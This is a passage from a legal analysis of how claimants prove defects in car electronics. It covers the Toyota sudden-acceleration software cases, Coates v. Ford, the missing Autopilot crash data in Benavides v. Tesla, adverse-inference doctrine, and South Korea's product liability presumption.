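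NHTSA also had evidence for a different explanation, that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal. The evidence came from crash investigations and from event data recorders, which store readings such as speed and pedal position around a crash. It led NHTSA to research whether better pedal design could prevent this mistake in all makes of car. The evidence also made the first condition of section 3 harder to meet. If pedal errors cause most crashes of this type, a car shooting forward into a wall is not the kind of accident that ordinarily results from a defect.

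### St. John v. Toyota

On 15 April 2009, Ida St. John, aged 83, stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign in front of a school in Columbus, Georgia. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake to turn right, the car "just went wild" and kept going faster although she was trying to brake. It crossed the school grounds, hit a sign and a pine tree, and crashed into a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. She later died, and her estate continued the claim.

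Toyota asked for judgment without a trial because the estate could not identify a software fault that had caused the crash. Judge James Selna of the federal court in California decided the request under Georgia law in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013).

The estate's experts had found many weaknesses in the software. The engine computer ran several tasks at once, and the experts explained that corrupted memory could stop one of them, which they called task death. One large task, which the court called Task X, calculated the throttle angle, checked for failures and activated the fail-safes. If Task X died, the throttle would freeze at its current angle. This could explain why a moving car would not slow down, but not why a stationary car would take off, because its throttle would freeze almost closed. Selna therefore did not allow Michael Barr,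 the estate's main software expert, to testify about the death of Task X in particular.

The closest the estate came to a specific cause was a bug found by another expert, Carl Muckenhirn, who thought it could move the throttle from idle, at about 6.5 degrees, to fully open, at 84 degrees. Selna excluded evidence of the bug because Muckenhirn had agreed that it could be tested and nobody had tested it, apparently because the experts had found it too late. According to OC Weekly, Selna had already struck out a report on a newly found bug that arrived four months after the deadline. He was more lenient about faults that no test could reproduce, and did not expect the experts to "test the untestable". They had counted more than 16 million possible combinations of task deaths, whose effects also depended on what the car was doing at the time.

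Selna also barred the experts from telling the jury that software had caused the crash. They had identified many possible causes, but he found the connection to this crash "too tenuous". He still allowed claims that the car's design was defective and that Toyota should have warned drivers to go to a jury.

Selna's main reason was that Toyota's engine computer did not record software failures. Georgia courts had already accepted circumstantial evidence of a manufacturing defect where a tyre blowout destroyed the material that might have shown the flaw. They had not clearly done so for design defects, but Selna predicted that Georgia's highest court would, because the estate could not be expected to "trace the untraceable". An empty log would have supported Toyota if the computer had recorded such failures, but because it did not, the lack of evidence was "merely inconclusive".

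Toyota pointed out that Georgia courts had refused to infer a defect merely because brakes or airbags failed. Selna replied that both sides in those cases agreed something had failed and disagreed about why, whereas here they disagreed about whether anything had failed. If the jury believed that St. John had not pressed the accelerator, the car must have malfunctioned.

This deals well with pedal error, but it does not show that the malfunction came from the original design. The car was about four years old, and the estate's own experts also argued that corrosion had made the throttle valve stick. Selna relied on the evidence about the software to fill this gap. For example, two sensors measured the position of the accelerator pedal so that each could check the other, but both signals passed through the same chip, where a single failure could give both the same wrong value. The estate also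 had evidence that Toyota could feasibly have used a better brake override that closed the throttle whenever it stayed open while the driver was braking. This evidence gave a jury reasons to suspect the design, though none of it showed that the chip had failed that day.

The estate's case had not reached a jury by December 2013, when Selna halted about 200 federal claims so the parties could negotiate. According to Malay Mail's *Toyota to begin settlement talks over acceleration suits* (2013), he had planned the first trial for the following March.

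### Bookout v. Toyota

State court juries decided two cases in October 2013. On 10 October, Toyota (2013) announced that a Los Angeles jury had rejected a claim by the family of Noriko Uno, who died in a 2006 Camry. Her family argued that the car was defective because it had no brake override. Two weeks later, an Oklahoma jury ruled against Toyota in a case that depended heavily on the company's source code, the human-readable text of its software.

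In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in her 2005 Camry with her friend Barbara Schwarz when the car would not slow down. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota, Bookout pulled the parking brake, leaving a 150-foot skid mark from one rear tyre and a 25-foot mark from the other. The car ran down the ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Schwarz died, and Bookout spent five months recovering from head and back injuries.

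Barr was an expert in this case too. He read the code in a secure room in Maryland with five cubicles. Guards made sure nobody carried paper in or out, or wore a belt or a watch. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013), he wrote that he had led a team of seven engineers since January 2012. His report was 800 pages long.

His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* (Barr), set out how he thought the car could run away. The computer ran 24 tasks, and one wrong bit in memory could kill any of them. If one of them, Task X, died, another task would go on holding the throttle open at the last angle it had received, and the accelerator pedal would have no effect. The main computer's five fail-safe modes would also stop working, because they were part of Task X. A separate program, the watchdog, was meant to restart the computer when a task died, but it could not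 detect most task deaths. A second chip provided a last check, but if the driver was already touching the brake when Task X died, this check would act only after she took her foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

Tests on real cars supported parts of this account. In one, a car set to 68 miles an hour accelerated past 90 after Task X died, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. That test does not show how often the task dies on the road, or that it died in Bookout's car.

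Barr also explained why NASA might have missed the problem. Toyota had told NASA that the main chip's memory could detect and correct wrong bits, but in the 2005 Camry it could not. Toyota had also said that the program used 41 per cent of an area of memory called the stack, but Barr calculated that it used up to 94 per cent, leaving little room before the stack overflowed into other data. NASA had never received the code for the second chip. Barr was working for the claimants, but another engineer with access could check these specific technical points.

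Barr admitted that he could not identify the software defect with complete certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence, but he concluded that an undetected death of Task X was more likely than not. That conclusion went further than Selna had allowed in St. John's case. One reason may be that Bookout's car was already moving with its throttle open, the situation that the death of Task X explains best. The Oklahoma judge, Patricia Parrish, had rejected Toyota's motion against Barr's evidence before the trial, according to a news report that Cole Legal Group (2013) reposted.

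The jury decided for the claimants on 24 October and awarded $3 million in total. On the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for Bookout's own claims, the jurors found Toyota liable on the product liability claim but not for deceit. They also found that it had acted with reckless disregard for her rights, though not with malice. The finding of reckless disregard made punitive damages possible, but Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide on an amount. Toyota said it disagreed with the verdict and would defend its products in other courts, according to *Oklahoma Toyota ruling notable for arguing electronic defect caused acceleration* (2013).

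Jurors do not give reasons on a form like this. They may have accepted Barr's account of Task X, or they may have believed that Bookout was braking and that a car with such poor software was probably to blame.

### Ruling out the wrong pedal

According to Beasley Allen, Bookout's law firm, Toyota argued that she had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. This explanation is hard to rebut because it accounts for nearly everything a software fault would: the car speeds up, the driver is certain she is braking, and an engineer later finds nothing wrong.

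Suppose, for illustration, that pedal error causes nine of these crashes for every one that an electronic fault causes. To show that an electronic fault is the more probable explanation, a claimant then needs evidence that is more than nine times as likely to exist after an electronic fault as after a pedal error. The driver's testimony is unlikely to be strong enough by itself, because a driver who presses the wrong pedal normally thinks it is the brake and will honestly say so.

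Bookout's lawyers had evidence besides her own account. One of them, Graham Esdale, told Safety Research & Strategies that Toyota "just couldn't explain" the skid marks, which he said showed that she was braking. The marks do show that she was trying to stop, but if they came from the parking brake, they don't show where her foot was. A driver pressing the accelerator by mistake might well pull the parking brake too. Barr also cited a calculation that the car would have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed, but this is equally true if Bookout was holding it open herself. Schwarz's account, which Barr cited as eyewitness testimony that Bookout was alert and using the brakes, was more useful. Photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and inspectors found no mechanical fault.

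St. John's estate had less evidence. One of Toyota's experts, an occupational therapist who specialised in older drivers, described factors that put St. John at risk of a crash. The car's recorder showed an impact speed of 44 to 48 miles an hour, while the estate's accident expert calculated that full acceleration could have produced 51. He thought the difference might mean she was braking, but it might also mean the throttle was not fully open.

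Selna did not require the estate to disprove pedal error before trial. At that stage a judge has to assume that the claimant's witnesses are telling the truth, and St. John had testified that she did not press the accelerator. Selna barred the software and engineering experts from stating as fact that she was braking, since they had not been there. They could say only that their theories assumed it. He also suggested asking the jury specifically whether she had pressed the accelerator. At trial, the estate would still have had to persuade the jury that she probably had not.

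A reliable recording of both pedals would answer most of these questions, which is why pedal data later became important in South Korean trials. Toyota vice president Takeshi Uchiyamada wrote in a May 2010 email that better recorder data would help the company investigate whether its electronic throttle could cause unintended acceleration.

### What access to the code achieved

The Toyota cases suggest that a court's power to order a manufacturer to hand over its source code reduces claimants' need for a presumption but doesn't remove it. By reading the code, Barr was able to show that the software could cause a runaway car and that Toyota's fail-safes might not stop it. Without access, the claimants would have had to argue against NASA's findings with little more than the drivers' testimony. But nobody could establish from the code what had happened in a particular incident, because the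 car's computer kept no record of it. Bookout's jury had to infer that from the skid marks and the witnesses, and in St. John's case even the experts could not establish it.

Examining the code also took a great deal of labour. According to Barr's slides, the engineers had access to it for about eighteen months. If all seven had worked on it full-time, that would be more than ten years of labour. The secrecy rules slowed the work. Only two lawyers at Beasley Allen could use the source-code database, and Toyota opposed the firm's request to admit more members of its trial team. When Toyota's lawyers questioned Muckenhirn in a deposition (sworn testimony taken out of court) about the bug he had found, he did not have the code in front of him and could not remember all the conditions that triggered it. Given these constraints, it is not surprising that such an important discovery came after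 the deadline.

The claimants could afford this because many of them shared the work. Barr wrote that lawyers for numerous parties had hired him, and the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota looks to settle sudden-acceleration lawsuits* reported that more than 300 suits were still pending in December 2013. Toyota paid about $1.6 billion to settle claims that the scandal had reduced the value of its cars, according to Insurance Journal (2013). Somebody injured by a less common machine would probably have to pay for the whole investigation.

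Reversing the burden of proof would have spared the claimants this expense, but Toyota would then have had to prove that its software did not cause the crash. It could not have shown that the electronics were incapable of causing sudden acceleration, since NASA considered such proof unrealistic, and the engine computer kept no record that might have cleared the software in a particular crash. Toyota could have won only by proving another cause, usually pedal error. Without good recordings it would often have failed, and would have paid for many crashes that drivers caused themselves. But it would also have had a strong reason to install better recorders.

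### When the computer survives the crash

In *Coates v. Ford*, which the Third Circuit decided on 31 August 2026, the car's computer was still available but held no record of the accident. Millentine Coates said she was driving her 2002 Ford Explorer in the US Virgin Islands in September 2016 when the airbags went off for no reason, and she lost control and hit a hillside. The computer, called the restraint control module, detected crashes, fired the airbags and was supposed to record every deployment. Neither side could explain why it had not recorded this one.

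The module did contain old fault codes, some concerning the circuits that fire the airbags. Coates's expert found them "very suspicious" but could not say what had caused them or whether they were related to the accident. He recommended taking the module apart, and finding and testing a front sensor that the experts had been unable to locate, but nobody did either.

Porter predicted that the Virgin Islands' highest court would adopt section 3 but would not apply it to a product that the claimant could still inspect. Coates argued that a module that fails to record a crash is the "functional equivalent" of one that the crash has destroyed. Porter disagreed because the module and the rest of the airbag system still existed and Coates had not finished examining them. Courts are divided. Some have applied the doctrine to products that survived, though Porter noted that they usually gave little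 explanation.

Porter's approach is hard to reconcile with Selna's. St. John's estate had both the Camry and the source code, and Selna still allowed circumstantial evidence because the software left no trace of its failures. One could distinguish the cases because the estate's experts had done almost everything possible, while Coates had ignored her own expert's advice, which Porter did hold against her. But his rule depends on whether the product is available, and under it St. John's estate would probably have lost.

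For software, this could exclude nearly everyone. A program is rarely lost in an accident, because the manufacturer has other copies. But the contents of the computer's memory at the moment of the failure disappear, and no later inspection can recover them. If courts treated this temporary data as part of the product, Porter's rule would allow cases like St. John's. Porter's answer to Coates about the missing crash data suggests that he would not treat it that way.

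Porter also held that Coates would have lost even if section 3 had applied. The Explorer was fourteen years old, with more than 93,000 miles, three owners, several repairs and at least one earlier collision behind it, so any fault in the airbag system could have developed after Ford sold it. This is a good argument about wiring and sensors, which wear out or get damaged, but a weaker one about software, which does not wear out. A bug that caused an accident after fourteen years was probably there from the beginning unless somebody had changed the code. But Coates could not show whether the program, the module's hardware or the wiring had failed. The data that might have identified the cause was missing, and under Porter's rule its absence did not help her because the module itself had survived.

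## Tesla's crash data: evidence withheld, lost or never recorded

Ida St. John and Millentine Coates had no crash data because their cars' computers recorded nothing about their accidents. The car in *Benavides v. Tesla* recorded a great deal and sent it to Tesla within minutes, but Tesla later told the claimants that it had never received the full record. The difference matters because whether a court may draw an adverse inference depends on why the evidence is missing.

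### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, Dillon Angulo and Naibel Benavides Leon stopped beside a road in Key Largo, Florida, to look at the stars (Kushner 2026, *Paint It Black*). George McGee was approaching in a 2019 Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to supervise. McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car ran through a T-intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit the couple's parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck them both. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo survived with severe injuries.

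Benavides Leon's sister, Neima Benavides, sued Tesla in 2021 on behalf of the estate, and Angulo sued in 2022. They argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on a road it was not designed for, that the car did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that it should have braked. Both sides agreed that McGee had driven badly, and he settled with the claimants separately. Tesla argued that he alone caused the crash because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

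The claimants could therefore say what was wrong with the design, whereas the Toyota drivers had to infer an unknown defect. They needed the data to show what the car had detected and how it had responded. The driver's mistake was also less damaging to their case. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Angulo and Benavides Leon were bystanders, so a jury could blame McGee and still hold Tesla partly responsible.

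### The missing snapshot

In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom described how Tesla's system normally works. After a crash, the car's computer compresses its data into a package called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's servers unpack the files, and the company can use them to make an "augmented video" of what the car saw, processed and commanded.

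Tesla's servers confirmed they had received the snapshot from McGee's car, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. From then on, only Tesla could easily read the data.

The police tried to get the snapshot first. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts, reports that Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. Riso testified that the lawyer told him to write a letter instead, and told him what to put in it. The letter did not ask for the snapshot, and Tesla sent call logs and an owner's manual. In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data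 was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that claim after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

The claimants asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it could not find a snapshot. In August 2024 the claimants obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the claimants, objected strongly because starting the computer could trigger a software update that would overwrite the evidence.

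The two sides eventually agreed to let the claimants' team work from a forensic copy, which reproduces everything on a memory chip, including files marked for deletion. Those files usually stay on the chip until new data overwrites them. In October 2024, the hacker opened the copy and within minutes found the missing data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The hacker did not testify. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, explained the data to the jury and called it a "treasure-trove".

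### What the data showed

According to Electrek, the data showed that Autopilot was steering and that McGee neither braked nor took over the steering. The car could issue a warning to take over immediately, but it did not. Its map marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone", yet Autopilot kept running at full speed.

The claimants' team used the data to make its own augmented video. Thadani and Siddiqui report that it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. At 62 miles an hour, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds, so a warning at that point would probably have come too late for a man reaching for his phone. The claimants also said that the radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact. A warning or automatic braking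 would have had more chance to help then. The map marking was better evidence for them because it suggested that Tesla could have stopped Autopilot from operating there at all, which did not depend on these few seconds.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury the same video showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. He called the data "an amazingly helpful piece of information" and said Tesla would never have thought of hiding it.

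### Tesla's explanation and the judge's ruling

Tesla admitted that it had held the snapshot from the beginning but maintained that it had honestly failed to find it. Its staff had searched for two identifiers, one assigned to the car's Autopilot computer and one to the trip. Neither search found a snapshot, so they concluded that the car had never sent one. Smith called the company "clumsy" and the episode a "ridiculous perfect storm".

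The claimants believed Tesla had hidden the data and tried to delete it. They asked Bloom to enter a default judgment, which would have decided the case against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the car as defective. Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a court to do either when a party disobeys an order to disclose evidence. Courts usually impose penalties this severe only when the party acted wilfully or in bad faith, the disobedience harmed the other side's case, and the court finds that no milder penalty would work.

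Bloom refused both requests on 14 April 2025. She accepted that Tesla could have searched more carefully, but did not find enough evidence that it had withheld the data on purpose or tried to destroy it. The claimants also had everything they had asked for, and the trial was still three months away. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs of recovering and analysing the data, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

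Electrek's accusation that Tesla lied therefore goes further than the court did, though there was some evidence to support it. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. That would make an indexing error less likely, but it does not establish who deleted the copy or why.

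Paying costs is a light penalty for a company of Tesla's size. If the Highway Patrol had thrown away the computers, the claimants would have gone to trial without the snapshot or any proof that Tesla had received it. A company that hides evidence risks little if it expects to pay only the cost of finding it. Bloom's ruling makes sense if the failure was a mistake, but it would not deter a company that could make deliberate concealment look like a mistake.

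### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, after a three-week trial, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (33 per cent of the jury's $70 million valuation of Angulo's losses). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which it did not reduce for McGee's share of the blame, bringing the total to about $243 million.

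In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the claimants had called three witnesses solely to testify about the data. By Tesla's account, Bloom ruled at the end of the evidence that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but still let the claimants argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla also quoted Mary Cummings, one of the claimants' experts, who told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

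Tesla objected that strict liability concerns the car, and that nothing its staff did after the crash could make a 2019 Model S defective. That is correct, but evidence that engineers had studied the data and hidden it might still suggest that they thought the car was at fault. However, the jurors could see the data for themselves, so the staff's opinion of it added little on whether the design was defective, and hearing how the data disappeared could easily have made the jurors angry.

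Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief in July asking the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) records another brief filed that month, in which business groups object to making manufacturers adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and no decision had been reported by early December.

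### The goldsmith and the jewel

The claimants recovered the snapshot, so the jury did not have to guess what it contained. Courts have had to guess about missing evidence for centuries. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a piece of jewellery and took it to a goldsmith's shop to have it valued. The apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh it. The goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence, and when the boy refused, the apprentice gave him back the setting without the stones.

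The boy sued, but could not prove the value of stones he no longer had. Chief Justice Pratt told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not "of the finest water", they should presume the strongest against him and award the value of the best jewel that would fit the setting.

This presumption covered only the jewel's value, which the goldsmith could have settled by producing the stones. The boy had already proved that he had a better claim to the jewel than the goldsmith and that the shop had kept it.

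One reason for the ruling is that a goldsmith with a cheap stone would have produced it to save money, so his failure to produce it suggests that it was valuable. This inference about probability is correct only under certain conditions. Another reason is that he should not profit from keeping the stone. This justifies the award even if the stone was probably ordinary, because a goldsmith who had to pay only for an average stone would gain whenever he kept a fine one.

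### Why silence can be evidence

Suppose that a crash claim is worth $1 million if it succeeds, and that the parties will settle for $1 million multiplied by the probability that a defect caused the crash. The claimant knows that the manufacturer has a log of the crash. Depending on what the log contains, the probability that a defect caused the crash is 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, and these five values are equally likely before anyone reads it. Disclosing the log costs nothing, and nobody can forge one.

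If manufacturers never disclosed their logs, the claimant would learn nothing from silence, so she would assume the average, 50 per cent, and ask for $500,000. But a manufacturer whose log indicates 10 or 30 per cent can save money by disclosing it. Once those manufacturers disclose, only those with logs at 50, 70 or 90 per cent remain silent. Their average is 70 per cent, so the claimant would now ask a silent manufacturer for $700,000.

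A manufacturer whose log shows a 50 per cent probability of a defect then does better to disclose it and pay $500,000. The remaining logs, at 70 and 90 per cent, average 80, so a manufacturer with a 70 per cent log discloses too. Only the manufacturer with the worst log has no reason to disclose, so the claimant can infer a 90 per cent probability of a defect from silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists now call the process unravelling.

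The example uses a settlement because the price changes with the probability, whereas at trial a manufacturer simply wins or loses. If the claimant's other evidence is too weak to meet her burden of proof, the manufacturer can win without producing even an excellent log, so its silence is very weak evidence of what the log contains. An adverse inference makes silence risky. If the court warns in advance that it will presume the worst, a manufacturer with a good log has a reason to produce it, and silence becomes evidence that the log is bad.

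### When silence proves little

The argument no longer holds if the manufacturer may have no log. Suppose that a defect caused 50 of 100 crashes and that a log always reveals the cause. If the manufacturer has every log and discloses all the favourable ones, it is silent only about the 50 crashes that a defect caused. Now suppose that 40 of the logs never reached it, for reasons unrelated to the cause of the crash. It discloses the 30 favourable logs it has and withholds the 30 unfavourable ones. It is then silent about 70 crashes, and a defect caused 50 of them, or 71 per cent. If 80 logs are missing, it is silent about 90 crashes and the figure falls to 56 per cent, close to the 50 per cent for all crashes.

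In *Benavides*, Tesla said that the car had never sent the snapshot of crash data, and before October 2024 the claimants could not tell whether this was true. To get an adverse inference, they needed evidence that the snapshot existed. They found that evidence only because the police had kept the car's computers for five years.

Disclosure may also be expensive, because a manufacturer might have to reveal source code to a competitor's expert or spend months extracting data. If disclosure costs $250,000 in the settlement example, a manufacturer with a 50 per cent log would pay $750,000 in total if it disclosed the log, but only $700,000 if it stayed silent along with those whose logs are worse. It therefore stays silent, and the claimant should assume 70 per cent instead of 90. This is why courts often restrict who may see confidential evidence, as they did with Toyota's code, since silence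 is more suspicious when disclosure is cheaper. Expense is a weak excuse for withholding a crash log, though, because a log usually reveals much less about a company's technology than its source code does.

A crash record can also be ambiguous in a way that the jewel in *Armory* was not, since both sides there would have agreed on which of two jewels was better. The Tesla snapshot showed that the driver did not brake and the car did not warn him, and each side presented it as helpful to its case. A company that cannot predict how a jury will read a record may prefer to keep it private even if it believes that the product worked. Anyone who presumed the worst about the snapshot might have imagined that Autopilot had steered towards the couple while McGee was trying to brake, which the recovered data did not show.

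### Careless loss and Rule 37(e)

American courts used to disagree about whether to presume that evidence a company lost through carelessness would have hurt its case. The 2015 version of Rule 37(e) settled the question in federal courts for electronically stored information. The rule applies only if a party should have preserved the information for a current or expected lawsuit but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the lost information can't be restored or replaced.

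If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as making the careless party pay costs or letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, and was not merely grossly negligent, before presuming that the information was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, or ending the case.

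The reasoning follows from the argument about silence. A company that deliberately destroys a log has probably read it and disliked what it found, whereas a log lost by accident is as likely to have helped the company as to have hurt it, because the company did not choose which log to lose. The rule's drafters also worried that fear of inconsistent penalties made companies spend too much on preserving data, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2016) noted in a case about a dealer that lost its old emails while changing providers. The judge penalised the dealer, but not in the way its opponent, Chrysler, had requested.

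The evidence of intent is usually inside the company too. An outsider can show that a file is missing, but only employees know whether someone deleted it to win a lawsuit. The rule recreates the problem that an adverse inference is supposed to solve, because the claimant has to prove a fact about the defendant's private conduct before the court will help with the missing evidence. Bloom did not apply Rule 37(e) to Tesla. The rule covers only lost data that cannot be restored or replaced, and the snapshot had been recovered. But her ruling on bad faith under Rule 37(b) suggests how hard intent would have been to prove if the data had been permanently lost.

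### Withheld evidence

When a company refuses to hand over a record it has, the court can order disclosure, give the company another chance and warn it of the consequences. If the company still refuses, Rule 37(b) allows the court to treat the disputed fact as proved. This is fair to a company whose record would help its case, because it can escape the penalty at any time by producing the record. The EU's 2024 directive similarly requires courts to presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.

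Tesla refused disclosure more clearly in another fatal crash case, in a Florida state court, than in *Benavides*. The judge ordered it twice in 2023 to give the family internal test reports. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla handed over thousands of other pages in March 2025 but none of the reports. It produced 123,000 pages of reports and other testing documents on 25 July, four days before a hearing on penalties. Electrek reported that one of Tesla's witnesses said employees could find the reports by clicking on links. In October the judge found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded the orders, and rejected as "not credible" its claim that it had not located any reports.

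The state case differs from *Benavides* mainly in the proof available. In both cases Tesla said it could not find something it had, but in the state case a witness explained how easy it was to find. Claimants may have more trouble getting such proof in future. The hacker who found the snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to the data in its cars, and that recovering it after a similar crash today would be impossible. If so, claimants will depend almost entirely on what the manufacturer chooses to disclose or a court forces it to disclose.

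### Destroyed evidence

Unlike withheld evidence, destroyed evidence can't be produced, so ordering the company to disclose it is useless. The court must either presume what the evidence contained or let the claimant bear the loss. Whether the company destroyed it on purpose matters because intent is a clue to the contents and a reason for punishment.

A court may rule against a party because it destroyed evidence, as happened in a lawsuit between two self-driving start-ups. WeRide had accused its rival AllRide of taking its technology. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) recounts that AllRide left an automatic deletion setting on, which destroyed emails across the company. AllRide admitted this the night before a hearing in August 2019, about two months after discovering it. It had also wiped former employees' computers and started using an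 app whose messages erase themselves, which is harder to explain as an oversight than forgetting a setting. Judge Edward Davila entered default judgment against AllRide and two of the people WeRide had sued.

Claimants can lose evidence too, and a manufacturer may try to use the loss against them. Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), advised Tesla owners to ask their insurers to keep a wrecked car until someone has found out what happened. In *Vail v. Hyundai Motor America*, heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Oklahoma, Hyundai asked the judge to dismiss a claim because the owners had left their vehicle at a Hyundai-branded dealership, where evidence had supposedly disappeared. The judge refused, finding no bad faith and no proof that relevant evidence had been lost.

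### Evidence that never existed

If a manufacturer never recorded the crash, it has no data to withhold or lose, so Rule 37(e) does not help the claimant. The claimant also cannot infer a defect from the missing log, because the log would be missing whether or not a defect caused the crash. Selna was therefore right to treat the lack of a software record in St. John's case as inconclusive.

One can still argue that the manufacturer should bear the consequences when data was never recorded, because it decided before the sale what the product would record and the driver had no say. The German duty to secure findings, which the courts imposed on bottlers, rests on a similar idea. A court that applied this reasoning to cars would not have to assume that the missing data would probably have hurt the manufacturer, but it would have to decide what a reasonable manufacturer would have recorded, at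 what cost, and whether the recording would have answered the question in dispute.

Without such a rule, Tesla might have been better off recording nothing. The claimants used data that Tesla's system had recorded to make the video they played to the jury, and Tesla's failure to find that data became part of the case against it. If the Model S had stored nothing, the claimants would not have had their evidence about the map and the missing warning, and could not have accused anyone of a cover-up.

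## South Korea's statutory presumption and sudden acceleration claims

South Korean drivers who say that their car accelerated by itself usually have a crash record, but it usually supports the manufacturer. Since April 2018, Article 3-2 of the Product Liability Act, which legislators passed to help people in this position, has required courts to presume a defect once the claimant proves three facts. Yet by mid-2024 no claimant had won a sudden acceleration case in the Supreme Court.

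### From an exploding television to Article 3-2

The Supreme Court had been easing the claimant's burden for decades. In 1977 it presumed a defect in chicken feed after hens that ate it laid far fewer eggs, although nobody had identified the harmful ingredient. In 2000 it considered a television that exploded during ordinary viewing. The set was about a year past its intended service life, but the court reasoned that a television should not explode even then. It held that once a consumer proves that the accident happened in an area under the manufacturer's exclusive control, and that such accidents do not ordinarily happen without somebody's negligence, the manufacturer must prove that something other than a defect caused the accident.

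Parliament added a version of this rule to the Act in an amendment listed under 18 April 2017 (Korea Fair Trade Commission, 2017). It took effect a year later. The claimant must prove that the harm occurred during normal use of the product, that its cause lay within the manufacturer's effective control, and that such harm does not ordinarily occur without a defect. "Effective" control is a little easier to prove than the "exclusive" control required in the television case, and the claimant no longer has to mention negligence.

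If the claimant proves all three, the court must presume that the product was defective when the manufacturer supplied it and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption by proving another cause. It can also still raise the Act's general defences, which include the development risk defence, according to The Legal 500's *Product Liability* (2022).

The usual justification for the presumption is that consumers lack professional knowledge and have difficulty collecting evidence, and Mondaq's *Criminal Liability And Burden Of Proof In Household Chemical Product Defect Cases* (2021) refers to both. The rule is stronger than section 3 of the American Restatement, which only permits an inference. But a Korean claimant benefits from it only after proving all three conditions, and one of them, normal use, is very hard to prove in sudden acceleration cases.

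### The crash in Gangneung

In December 2022, a woman was driving her 12-year-old grandson, Lee Do-hyun, through the city of Gangneung in a Tivoli Air, a small SUV made by SsangYong Motor, now KG Mobility. The car sped up, hit another vehicle and kept going until it crashed, killing Do-hyun. His family sued the manufacturer, claiming that a software defect in the engine computer had caused the acceleration and that the automatic emergency brake should have stopped the car.

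The car's event data recorder showed the accelerator fully pressed, and the National Forensic Service concluded that the driver had probably used the wrong pedal. The family thought the recorder's figures were suspicious because the car had gained only about 6 km/h in the last five seconds, from 110 to 116, which seemed very little at full throttle.

On 19 April 2024 a court-appointed expert ran a road test in Gangneung with another 2018 Tivoli Air. The Asia Business Daily's *"No Possibility of Pedal Misoperation" Conclusion* reports that the test had four parts, the first with the accelerator fully pressed, and that KG Mobility supplied the diagnostic device fitted to the car. According to Daum News' *KG Mobility refutes results of re-enactment test*, the results supported the family's claim that the grandmother had not pressed the accelerator. KG Mobility disputed the results in June.

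This test was sensible because it compared the recorder's pedal reading with how fast such a car gains speed, which the recorder could not influence. But small differences in conditions can substantially change a gain of a few kilometres an hour. A 3 per cent uphill slope would reduce a car's speed gain over five seconds by about 5 km/h. The accident car had also already hit another vehicle, which could have damaged it. A mismatch between the test and the recording is therefore a reason to doubt the recording, but it does not prove that the pedal reading was false.

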